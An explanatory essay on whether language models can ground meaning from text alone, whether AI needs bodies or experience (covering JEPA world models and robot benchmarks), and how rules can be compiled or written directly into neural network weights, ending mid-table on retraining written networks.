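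People blind from birth offer another comparison, since they learn about colour mainly through language. In 2019 Judy Kim and colleagues gave 20 of them several tasks about the appearance of animals. Their answers agreed substantially with those of sighted people about size, shape and texture, but not about colour, even though colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. The blind participants seemed to work out what animals looked like from what kind of animal they were and where they lived, rather than from remembered descriptions. That method works better for texture than for colour.

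A second study, in 2021, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say bananas are yellow. But both groups reasoned about colour in the same way. They thought two bananas were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. Language seems to have taught the blind participants how colour works better than it taught them which things have which colours.

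A language model has read far more sentences about bananas than any person could hear, but people often leave out what is obvious. Bender and Koller give the example of four-legged dogs, which are common but rarely mentioned in writing. The blind participants had other senses and people to talk to. Their knowledge shows that someone can learn a lot about colour without sight, but not that a system could do so without any senses.

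Bender and Koller also cite research in which toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned names for things from someone looking at the same object as them, but not from a speaker behind a screen. This is good evidence about toddlers, but it doesn't show that a machine with millions of times as much text needs the same help.

### Do text and images lead to the same structure?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, such as text and photographs, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is correct, text would contain much of the structure that a system could learn from images.

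Comparing two networks takes care because their vectors don't share a coordinate system. Suppose a text model and an image model represent three things as follows.

| | Text model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Kitten | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Truck | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The text and image vectors for "cat" have a similarity of 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, as do those for each of the other items. But within the text model, cat and kitten have a similarity of 0.8, cat and truck 0, and kitten and truck −0.6. The image model gives the same three numbers, because its vectors are the text vectors turned by 90 degrees.

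Representational similarity analysis compares such lists of similarities and would find a perfect match here. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that brings the two sets of vectors closest together. A third method counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours in one model are also its neighbours in the other.

Ramidi and Scharp review the evidence that separately trained models share structure. In one study, a simulated learner already knew which images went with about 21 words. Given two new words and two new images, it chose the pairing that best preserved their similarities to the words and images it knew. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 83 known words, it was right about 90% of the time.

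Dominik Schnaus and colleagues matched the structure of image and language models without any examples of which image went with which word. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the resulting classifier was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

This is close to Bender and Koller's thought experiment with uncaptioned photographs, where they expected learning to be impossible. Somebody still had to choose the ten category names, and naming a picture is much easier than counting jumping dogs. But the result is strong evidence against the claim that the form of English contains no information about what its words refer to.

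Work on translation is also evidence against their argument. Ramidi and Scharp describe a method that aligns the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. For common pairs such as English and Italian, it matched or beat methods that started with known translations. This partly meets the condition in Bender and Koller's second concession, though translating single words is easier than translating sentences.

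The evidence for full convergence is much weaker. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures to measure how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours a language model and a vision model had in common. Even the best pairs of models shared only about 16% of these neighbours, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

Some of the apparent convergence may also come from how it is measured. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that wider and deeper networks tend to get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, the convergence in overall structure mostly disappeared, but significant agreement remained between text and image models on which items were close neighbours.

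Ramidi and Scharp list other possible explanations for shared structure. The training methods may impose it, since many of them use similar mathematics. It may also arise because people took the photographs and wrote the texts, so both show what humans on Earth notice.

Text and images also hold different information. In one study that Ramidi and Scharp describe, researchers estimated the wealth of neighbourhoods from satellite images and from a language model's descriptions of the same places. Images alone explained about 63% of the variation, and images and text together about 77%. Text therefore added information that the images didn't provide, which means the two sources had not completely converged.

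### Matching structure and reference

Even a perfect match would leave the traffic light problem, in which the colours could all shift by one place without breaking a rule. If a language had only the words "north", "east", "south" and "west", and sentences about which directions are opposite and which comes next clockwise, "north" could mean east, "east" could mean south and so on, and every sentence would still be true.

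English offers more clues, such as the sentence "The sun rises in the east", but that sentence helps only a reader who can identify the sun. More text rules out more readings, as in Harnad's dictionary, and the matching experiments suggest that it can rule out a great many. But those experiments matched the structure of text against the structure of images, and a system with text alone has only the first.

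The structure of two languages can also match around words that refer to nothing real. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" has almost the same position among English words as "dragão" has among Portuguese ones, close to the words for serpents and monsters. This is one reason they reject the idea that shared structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality.

They still think it can help solve the grounding problem. In their view, a language model's outputs have meaning if the patterns in its words match patterns in the world and the world caused those patterns in the right way. The second requirement addresses the compass example. "North" refers to north because people who used the word to find their way produced the text. But then the causal history mostly determines what words refer to, and Harnad's objection to the phrase "in the right way" applies here too.

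Their answer to the octopus thought experiment has a similar gap. They suggest that the octopus could learn what a coconut looks like by collecting images with a camera and aligning their structure with that of the islanders' messages. That might well work, but the octopus would then be learning from images as well as text.

### Is an inherited link enough?

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. People connect words to things through perception, action and taking responsibility for what they say, and a language model learns from the text they produce. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, and a reader connects the words to the city. Even if some of the model's internal states track features of the world, Floridi and colleagues consider this tracking parasitic on the grounding that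 people have already done.

One proposed formal test of reliability compares the claims a reader would draw from a model's answer with the claims a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. The model is sound on that question if every claim in the first set is also in the second, and any claim that isn't is a hallucination. By this standard, a customer-service chatbot fails if it correctly answers a programming question, because the company's documents don't support the answer. The test helps users decide when to trust a model, but it measures agreement with a body of text and can't show whether the model's words refer to anything.

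Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept most of this description. They agree that the model is linked to the world through people, and they call its complete dependence on them a substantial difference from the biological case. But they argue that an inherited link is still a link, since everyone's knowledge of uranium or ancient cities is largely inherited. Floridi and colleagues can answer that a person who reads about uranium has at least handled metal and seen rocks. That difference is real, but it seems to affect how well someone understands "uranium" more than whether the word refers to uranium.

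Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a position between the two sides, arguing that both tend to picture reference as a line from one word to one thing. He proposes that a word refers through a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, uses and corrections that together pick something out. Nobody can inspect another person's private link to Paris, so we judge that someone means Paris, France, and not Paris, Texas, from how they use the name, answer questions about it and accept corrections.

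People build such profiles partly from perception and memory. A language model has only the traces that perception and memory leave in text, which training turns into weights and patterns of activity. Rhee therefore allows that a model may have a derivative form of reference without human understanding. This helps explain how an inherited link could affect a model's behavior, which a history of word use alone cannot explain. He acknowledges that the evidence from inside models, such as features that respond to particular people or places, is indirect.

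These positions disagree more about what to call the result than about how language models work. Describing a model's reference as derivative seems accurate, and it fits both the success of the matching experiments and their need for images. A practical consequence is that a model with only text can compare one text with another, but has no independent way to detect a mistake they all share or a change in the world that nobody has written about yet.

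## Does advanced AI need sensors, a body or experience of its own?

A model with only text can't check that text against the world. This could limit its intelligence in general, or only its ability in some subjects. People who argue that AI needs a body often treat three claims as one, although different evidence would refute each.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Strong: no system can be highly intelligent without direct contact with the physical world | A system with no sensors or body that does work requiring great intelligence |
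| Weaker: some abilities require contact | A system that has such an ability without having learned from any sensory data |
| Weakest: contact makes learning cheaper | A system that learns the same skill without contact, using no more data or computing power |

### Intellectual work without a body

In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a system trained only on words and sentences would never reach a human level of understanding. According to the news site The Decoder, their reason was that much of what people and animals know is neither verbal nor symbolic. They predicted that such a system would fall short even if it were trained until the end of the universe.

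LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI, which builds a different kind of AI and reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun still thinks language models are useful but cannot lead to real intelligence.

A written exam can't settle whether advanced AI needs a body or experience of its own. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, points out that if people can put a concept into words, a model could learn the words without knowing the thing itself. Asking a text-only model to pick up a cup of coffee wouldn't be a fair test either. The strong claim therefore risks becoming unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that whatever a text model does well never required real intelligence. To avoid this, they have to name in advance some non-physical work that would count as requiring it.

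AI models without bodies already do advanced work. In 2022 few people would have denied that research mathematics counts as advanced, and an OpenAI model has since disproved a conjecture that had stood for 80 years. METR, an evaluation organisation, reported in November 2026 that public models complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

The first of three replies from defenders of the strong claim is that the leading models also train on images, so they are not strict counterexamples to a claim about words alone. But those images are recordings made by people, and it is hard to see how they could have helped with a construction in algebraic number theory.

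Another objection is that people with bodies wrote the training text. They did, so these successes don't show that intelligence could arise with no link to the world at all. But the objection doesn't support the strong claim, which was that the AI itself needs contact with the world.

The last reply is that real intelligence includes skills like folding laundry. On that definition the strong claim is true, but it then means only that some abilities require contact. LeCun's recent statements can be read this way. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report on a conference talk from September 2026, summarizes his message as the claim that language and tokens alone will never get AI across the threshold of the physical world. That claim is much easier to defend than the 2022 version, which now looks wrong.

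### Learning by predicting video

LeCun wants to build AI around a world model, which he defined in a talk at Brown University (2026) as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action the system might take. He would train it mainly on video. According to Litman's *The Annotated JEPA* (2026), LeCun regards language as an already compressed record of human knowledge, so predicting the next word teaches a system how people communicate. Predicting video requires it to learn how objects move and that they persist when hidden.

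The obvious way to do this is to predict the pixels of the next frame, but much of a video is unpredictable. Suppose a blade of grass is equally likely to bend left or right. A network that minimises squared error will predict a blur halfway between the two, and no amount of training will remove the error. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a learned description of the missing part instead of its pixels. For video, it works like this:

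1. Cut a clip into small blocks and hide some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes those vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts a vector for each hidden block.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and produces the target vectors.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

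If the predictor gives (0.6, 0.3) for a hidden block and the target is (0.9, 0.2), the loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The system produces its own targets, so nobody has to label anything, and the targets can leave out details such as which way the grass bends while keeping where the ball is going.

The same freedom would let the encoder turn every block into (0, 0), which would make every prediction perfect but teach the system nothing. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) calls this representation collapse. The usual precaution is the slow copy in step 4, whose weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights. Training sends no corrections through this copy, so it can't directly adjust the targets to match the predictions.

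Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied this method to more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, with no text. They then froze the encoder and trained small classifiers on its vectors. The encoder scored 75.3% on a test of recognising movements, while two encoders trained on captioned images scored 55.4% and 49.9%. It was slightly behind them at recognising objects in photographs, scoring 84.6% compared with 87.6% and 88.0%. Models therefore seem to learn things about motion from video that they don't learn from pictures and captions. The size of the lead is less certain, because V-JEPA 2's training data included clips from the same collection as the movement test (though not the test clips), and the other encoders processed each frame separately.

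### From watching to acting

Internet video shows what happens in the world, but not what a robot's commands will do. To learn that, V-JEPA 2 needed a second stage of training, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control, with a record of the arm's positions. The clips included both failures and successes, and weren't labeled by outcome or task. A new predictor learned to predict the vectors for the next frame from the current frame and a movement.

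The robot then plans from a photograph of the goal. Suppose the goal photograph becomes (1, 0), and the model predicts that moving left leads to (0.2, 0.5) and moving right to (0.8, 0.1). The distances from the goal are 1.3 and 0.3, so moving right is better. The real system compares 800 random movements this way, generates new ones close to the best, and repeats this ten times. The robot then makes one movement, takes another picture and plans again.

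Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories against Octo, a 2024 vision-language-action model. Octo had been trained on over a million recorded robot movements, then on the whole collection from which V-JEPA 2's 62 hours were drawn. Each figure is based on 20 trials.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a given position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
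| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 10% | 65% |

They also adapted Cosmos, a video-generation model trained on 20 million hours of footage. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that a robot shouldn't have to predict pixels, at least when it has to decide within a reasonable time.

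People gave the robot a lot of help. For the tasks in the last two rows, they supplied a photograph of each stage, including one of the object already in the gripper, so they had done part of the planning. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Picking up a cup scored higher than grasping it, even though picking it up includes grasping it. With so few trials, and with the extra photographs, differences of 15 points mean little.

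V-JEPA 2.1, the direct successor to V-JEPA 2, came out in March 2026. Its main change is to apply the loss to the visible blocks as well as the hidden ones, so each block's vector records what is at that place. It grasped a cup in seven of ten trials, compared with six for V-JEPA 2, and in eight when it planned eight steps ahead. Its score for picking up and moving a cup stayed at eight out of ten. Mur-Labadia and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the gripper, which closed too early or opened slightly on the way.

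The newest model of this kind, from *LeWAM* (Balestriero, October 2026), is a single network trained both to predict the next state and to propose actions. Training prevents collapse directly by requiring the vectors to spread out evenly in all directions. Compared with earlier JEPA systems, the model raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and it plans 32.3 times faster. This is rapid progress, though the model still fails on more than half of the long tasks.

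LeCun often argues that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot has from all the text online. The comparison also raises a problem for his own approach, which trains models on video. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has seen about 16,000 hours of the world by the age of four. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as much video and failed to grasp a box three times out of four. Internet clips are short and low in detail, so an hour of video isn't equal to what a child sees in an hour. But children also spend those hours touching and dropping things, with brains that evolution has prepared for learning this way, so watching is probably only part of how they learn.

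蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, reports a more basic doubt from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says nobody knows exactly what a world model should model or whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence. The article also contrasts a chatbot, which explains a falling glass with hundreds of words on potential energy and stress waves, with a small child, who says that it breaks. Both are right about the glass, so the example is poor evidence that the chatbot lacks this knowledge.

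### Experience without senses

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", made a different case in their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that data from people can't take AI far beyond what people already know, so systems will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, quotes the four changes they expected:

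- Agents will learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations.
- They will act on their environment and observe it directly, not only through dialogue with people.
- Their rewards will come from effects in the environment, not from people's judgements in advance. A cake recipe, for instance, would earn its score from how the cake tasted and not from how good the recipe looked.
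- They will plan and reason about their experience, and not only in human terms.

Their first example of this new era, AlphaProof, has no senses. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they date the era's beginning to AlphaProof, which learned from "continual interaction with a formal proving system". AlphaProof proposes a step, and the proving system, Lean, accepts or rejects it. Similarly, a coding agent runs a test and gets an error message. Both act, observe a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and improve.

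A system can have experience without a body, as AlphaProof did when it learned largely by acting in a world of symbols. It can also have sensory data without experience of its own, since V-JEPA 2 learned almost entirely from video. AI's successes in mathematics and programming count against LeCun's 2022 claim, but they fit Silver and Sutton's argument well.

They don't show that experience can replace human data. AlphaProof started from a language model and problems that people had written, and the strongest general models also learn from human text before they practise. Experience is also easy to collect only where results come quickly and mistakes do little harm. A program can check a proof in seconds, but a drug trial takes years, and it would be unacceptable to let a self-driving car hit pedestrians so that it could learn to avoid them. This is a good argument for world models. The cognitive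 scientist Josh Tenenbaum says in 蒋's article that they let a mind simulate outcomes and avoid harmful mistakes in the real world.

Simulators are a compromise. They let a robot experience the consequences of its actions without touching anything real, but people have to supply the simulated physics, and the robot may learn any mistakes they make in it. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes how robots that once used simulation mainly to learn to walk now also use it to practise aligning gears and connecting cables.

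### How much robots need to learn from robots

Robots provide the best test of the two weaker claims. A vision-language-action model usually starts as a network trained on images and text, then learns from demonstrations to produce movements. The first stage helps it handle unfamiliar things. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its robot model RT-2, trained on web images and text as well as robot data, succeeded in 62% of situations that were not in its training data, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. RT-2 was also much larger, so the web data may not explain the whole gain.

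Robots can learn what a banana is from web data, but not how to recover after dropping one. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) adds JEPA-style prediction to a vision-language-action model. In its tests, two well-known models, π0 and π0.5, never tried again after a failed grasp, because their demonstrations didn't include second attempts. The new model, which had also trained on videos of people, who fumble and try again, reopened its gripper and tried again. It picked up a banana only about half the time, the same as π0.5, and failed to pick up peaches, whose irregular shape often led the arm outside its safety limits.

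Video of people can therefore replace some of the robot data, and more video helps. Le Fil Robotique's *Kairos 3.2* (2026) describes a robot model from December 2026 that learned from first-person video. Given a few examples of each task, the model's success rate on real robots rose from 46.4% with 50,000 hours of video to 75.0% with 200,000 hours. Four times as much video cut the failures by slightly more than half. If that rate continued, reaching 95% would take over three million hours, though two measurements can't establish that it would continue. Even 200,000 hours is about 34 years of waking life, so these models learn much more slowly than people do.

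Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) also describes a broadly pretrained model, which learned from video, images and audio before it learned to control robots. The company reports the highest success rate on the robot benchmark RoboLab-120, with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model. It says that the leading reasoning models plan well, but that their size and slow responses limit their use in robots.

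One way around this is to have a large model write the robot's program in advance. Docca reports that researchers now use leading AI agents to write readable code for robots. So a model that learned mostly from text can contribute a good deal to a physical task, as long as something else handles the sensing and fine movements.

In late 2026, robots' main weaknesses are in handling objects, completing long tasks and following instructions. Kairos 3.2's developers argue that physical skill isn't enough, because the agent in charge also has to direct the robot reliably when the instruction changes.

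### Ability by ability

The answer depends on the ability, and also on whether "contact" means sensory data or experience of acting.

| Ability | Sensory data | Experience of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems and writing software | Apparently unnecessary | Very useful; proof checkers and tests can supply it |
| Knowing what things look like | Text gives a rough idea, and images add much more | Unnecessary |
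| Recognising movements in video | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Planning a physical task | Necessary for finding out how things are arranged | Useful for learning which steps tend to fail |
| Handling objects | Necessary | Necessary, but a simulator or another robot can supply much of it |

Learning physical abilities probably takes fewer resources with contact with the world. V-JEPA 2 did better than Octo with far less robot data because it had first learned so much from video. Contact probably doesn't reduce the resources needed to learn mathematics, since cameras and robots would be expensive and teach the system little about number theory. Nobody has compared the resources needed to learn the same skill with and without contact under equal conditions.

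Little evidence supports the idea that a system needs experience *of its own*. V-JEPA 2 controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, using what it had learned from arms elsewhere. Popa (2026), in *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base*, reports that one company now uses a single world model for three very different kinds of machine. Unlike human skills, a network's weights can be copied, so one robot's practice can benefit thousands of others. A robot still needs its own working sensors when it acts, because recordings can't show it where objects are now.

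## How can rules or behaviour be built into a network's weights?

Copying one robot's weights into another passes on what the first robot learned. A designer can also set a network's weights before any learning, so that it starts out following a rule. Researchers have known how to do this very direct form of pre-wiring for over thirty years. It is harder to predict what will happen to the rule once the network starts learning.

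### Starting from a rule

In 1994 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik described KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network), a method that turns written rules into a network and then trains it. For the rule "C if A and B and not D", KBANN creates a unit for C with a weight of 4 from A, 4 from B and −4 from D. The unit adds a fixed bias of −6 to the weighted sum of its inputs, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the total x into an output between 0 and 1.

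| Inputs | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B true, D false | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
| A, B and D all true | 4 + 4 − 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| Only A true | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |

If an output above 0.5 counts as "true", the unit follows the rule in all eight possible cases. The output for C can feed into the unit for another rule, so a set of rules becomes a network with several layers. KBANN also adds weak connections from inputs the rules don't mention, so training can add new conditions to the rules.

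Suppose the training data contain a case where A, B and D are true and C is also true, so the exception for D was wrong. With the usual loss for yes-or-no answers, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is (output − target) × input. This is 0.12 − 1 = −0.88 for all three weights and the bias, since each input is 1. One update with a step size of 1 changes the weights to 4.88, 4.88 and −3.12, and the bias to −5.12. The output for this case rises from 0.12 to 0.82.

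The same step raises the output for the case where only A is true from 0.12 to 0.44, because that case also uses A's weight and the bias. Other training examples have to lower it again. If enough examples contradict the exception, the weight for D shrinks to about zero and the rule becomes "C if A and B". But the trained weights need not match any short rule.

Even bad rules can be a useful starting point. Towell, Shavlik and a colleague tested KBANN on promoters, stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The biologists' rules were so strict that they recognised none of the promoters in the data, but training improved on them. In this small test of 106 sequences, a network that started from the rules made 4 errors after training, compared with 8 for an ordinary network.

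### Building in a regularity

Designers more often build in knowledge through a network's architecture. The best-known example is convolution, which applies the same few weights at every position in an image. With the weights (−1, 1), each output is a pixel minus its left-hand neighbour. The strip (0, 0, 1, 1) gives (0, 1, 0), where the 1 marks the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves one place to the left, the strip becomes (0, 1, 1, 1) and the output becomes (1, 0, 0), so the 1 also moves one place to the left.

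Training sets the two weights, and the architecture ensures that whatever the network learns to detect in one place, it detects everywhere. This layer also has only two weights to learn, whereas a layer that connected each of 1,000 pixels to each of 1,000 outputs would have a million.

A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, and training can't change this. This constraint doesn't give the network any particular behaviour. An untrained convolutional network can't recognise anything, and the same design can learn to find cats or cracks in concrete. By contrast, a KBANN network follows a specific rule from the start, but training can erase that rule.

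A network may fail to learn a rule even when its architecture can express it. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, mentions a 2021 example involving the Game of Life, in which simple rules about neighbouring cells determine which cells on a grid live or die. A very small convolutional network can run the game perfectly with the right weights, but networks of that size rarely learn those weights. Writing the weights directly avoids this problem, if someone can work out what they should be.

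### Compiling whole programs

Tracr, software that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles programs written in the language RASP into transformer weights. It gives each variable in the program its own place in the network's vectors. Each "select" instruction becomes an attention head, and instructions that transform a value become part of the layers between attention steps.

A compiled attention head needs large weights. Suppose it should read only the previous position of three. Attention turns scores into shares by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. If the previous position scores 1 and the others 0, it gets e/(e + 2), or only 58% of the attention. If it scores 10, it gets more than 99.9%, which is close enough to an exact selection.

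Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to help researchers test methods for interpreting networks. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that a network whose mechanism is already known is a good control for such methods.

Tracr produces a new network for each program. A network that contains an interpreter can run different programs with the same weights, because the weights encode what each instruction does and the program is supplied as input. In March 2026 the company Percepta presented a transformer containing an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level format into which compilers can translate C and other languages.

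Flexibility can require a lot of computation, though. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes a project that compiled a simple processor into extra layers of a Qwen language model, and a successor that used the processor to run a tiny story-writing network as a C program. The large model had to generate about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story.

Chawla and Dhiman compiled a story-writing network directly into the larger model instead. They first trained it with on-off units and small whole-number weights, so that the larger model could reproduce its arithmetic exactly. It needs one token per character, but it predicts unseen stories less well than the other story network, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894 (lower is better). Training produced the behaviour in LM² and a compiler only moved it into the larger model, whereas the processor project's trained story network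 ran on instructions that people had designed.

### Language models that write weights

Tracr needs a program in RASP. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could turn a description of a game into the weights of a network that plays it. Astra wrote each network in a single reply, without running code, training anything or watching the network play. The researchers called this weight-space programming.

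The table compares its scores on three simplified Atari games with those of networks trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) gives the original scores. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment.

| Game | Astra's network | Astra's networks in the replication | PPO, 500 million steps |
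|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 | 25 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 | 55 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 89 |

Astra's huge lead on Breakout is probably due more to the PPO network's weakness than to Astra's strength. Goworek and colleagues note that another group reported a score of 679 with well-tuned PPO, although the set-ups may differ.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for networks to play two new versions of Breakout, one mirrored and one upside down. These networks scored 515 on average, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version. Astra was therefore not simply recalling a network from its training data.

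Astra in effect compiled a short program into the weights of the Breakout network. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network does not use any information about the bricks. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate the weights into Python without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

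Older models could already write such programs, so the new skill was translating a strategy into weights. When Goworek and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, its Breakout program scored 580 but its network scored only about 31.

That skill is less useful when nobody can write the strategy down. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again without training or access to images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit scored 82.0%, and a trained network of the same shape scored 96.7%. Astra could roughly describe the strokes that make up a 9, but its description didn't match most of the real 9s.

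### Editing a network that training produced

The result that got the most attention came from editing Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, and the model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on the mathematics test MATH-500 and from 21% to 62% on a test of following instructions.

The edit mostly reduced looping, in which the model repeated the same lines until it ran out of space. Maier reports that this happened on 93% of the MATH-500 problems before the edit and 33% after it. Astra found a direction in which the model's internal vectors shifted during a loop, and altered two layers to counteract the shift. The same approach barely helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Its score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability.

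Simpler methods may work as well. Qwen's documentation warns that the sampling settings used in the test, which control how the model picks each word, can cause loops. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke that found a much smaller gain under other settings. Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with a change of settings, so the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% does not show how much the edit improves on the best simple alternative. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, matched the edit with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. This took a couple of minutes of computing, whereas Astra had spent about eight hours, and it changed an eighth as many weights.

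The methods also differed more than the name suggests. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra worked from raw numbers alone only on small networks, while for Qwen it wrote Python and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Honnibal compares this to what a human engineer does, and Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a skilled researcher could do all the tasks. Both writers question how remarkable the results are, but the results are sound. An engineer at the AI company Hugging Face rebuilt the edited Qwen model from the published logs and re-ran its evaluation.

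Editing trained weights is harder than writing new ones because the editor has to find out what the existing weights do. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text. Claude did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers but relied on familiar datasets to interpret them. For example, it mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on animal photos, and labelled an output "frog" when that output depended on a feature for trees.

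*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a larger comparison, found a similar gap. It scored models from 0 to 1 on 42 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.83 at writing networks from scratch but 0.40 at repairing existing ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.86 and 0.57, though it skipped four of the repair tasks. When the damaged network was a language model, no model's repair came close to one found by gradient descent. The Claude models also did no better than guessing at recognising which requested edits were impossible.

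### Twenty unpublished games

Lehmann's study is the most informative test so far because it compares written weights with both ordinary programs and learned weights. It used 20 previously unpublished puzzle games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. Each game has 6 to 12 levels and ten visual styles, which can rotate the board, redraw the objects and change the colours. Lehmann held back half the styles and about half the levels, always including the last level.

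Nine language models from OpenAI and Anthropic each received a game's source code without the held-out levels, and had to produce a player that would work on those levels. In one version of the task, the model set the weights of a fixed network with 57,289 parameters. In another, it designed its own network, and in a third, it wrote a Python program. The models couldn't use training or search to find weights, but they could revise their work up to three times after seeing how it did on the levels they had been shown.

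| Player | Success on held-out levels |
|---|---|
| Python programs, four strongest writers | 97–100% |
| Networks of the writer's own design, same writers | 68–90% |
| Written weights in the fixed network, same writers | 33–56% |
| Weights learned from the shown levels, fixed network | at most 11% |
| Best repeating sequence of moves | 3.9% |

The written networks do use the screen to play the games. When Lehmann replaced it with a constant image, their success fell to 4% or less. They also coped well with new visual styles. When the style changed, written weights in the fixed network lost 1 to 8 points, while learned weights lost 34 to 79 points on levels they had trained on.

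Lehmann stresses that the comparison with learning is unequal. The writers read the rules in the source code, while the learning networks had to infer them from 15 to 30 starting positions per game and variations on them. A network of the same design solved 90% of the held-out levels when it also trained on them, so the design was capable of good play. The 11% therefore reflects how little can be inferred about a game's rules from a few levels, and isn't evidence that writing weights is generally better than learning them.

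The comparison with programs is fairer, because the same models wrote both the weights and the programs from the same source code. Programs did better than weights in 76 of the 80 combinations of game and strong model, and the gap was wider on harder games. Written weights in the fixed network succeeded 89% of the time on easy games, 27% on hard ones and never on the single hardest game, while programs stayed at 96% or above.

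Letting the writers design their own networks closed much of the gap because those networks could carry out logic directly. In them, 93% of the weights are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. They calculate "not x", for instance, as 1 minus x, after limiting x to between 0 and 1, and "x and y" as a product. Lehmann calls them programs in network form. Python programs restricted to similar loops and computing limits still did better, solving 91% compared with 79% for the networks, so the network format seems to lower the success rate by about 11 percentage points. A network was also slower, taking 36 milliseconds per move on one processor thread, compared with 0.8 for an unrestricted Python player.

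The design of the test explains some of this. The writers had to construct weights by reasoning alone, which favours neat, program-like networks. Every game also had rules that a program could capture. Natural images would better test whether language models can write the kind of network that training produces. The digit experiment suggests that they can't yet write such networks well.

### What later training does to written weights

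Putting a rule into a network is attractive mainly because learning could then improve it. Lehmann tested this by continuing to train written networks with PPO on six of the games. Their success rate on held-out levels fell from 50% to 1%. Most of the drop came before the first checkpoint, and random changes did about as much harm.

| Change to the written weights | Success on held-out levels |
|---|---|
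| None | 51% |
| Random noise, a ten-millionth of the typical weight | 31% |
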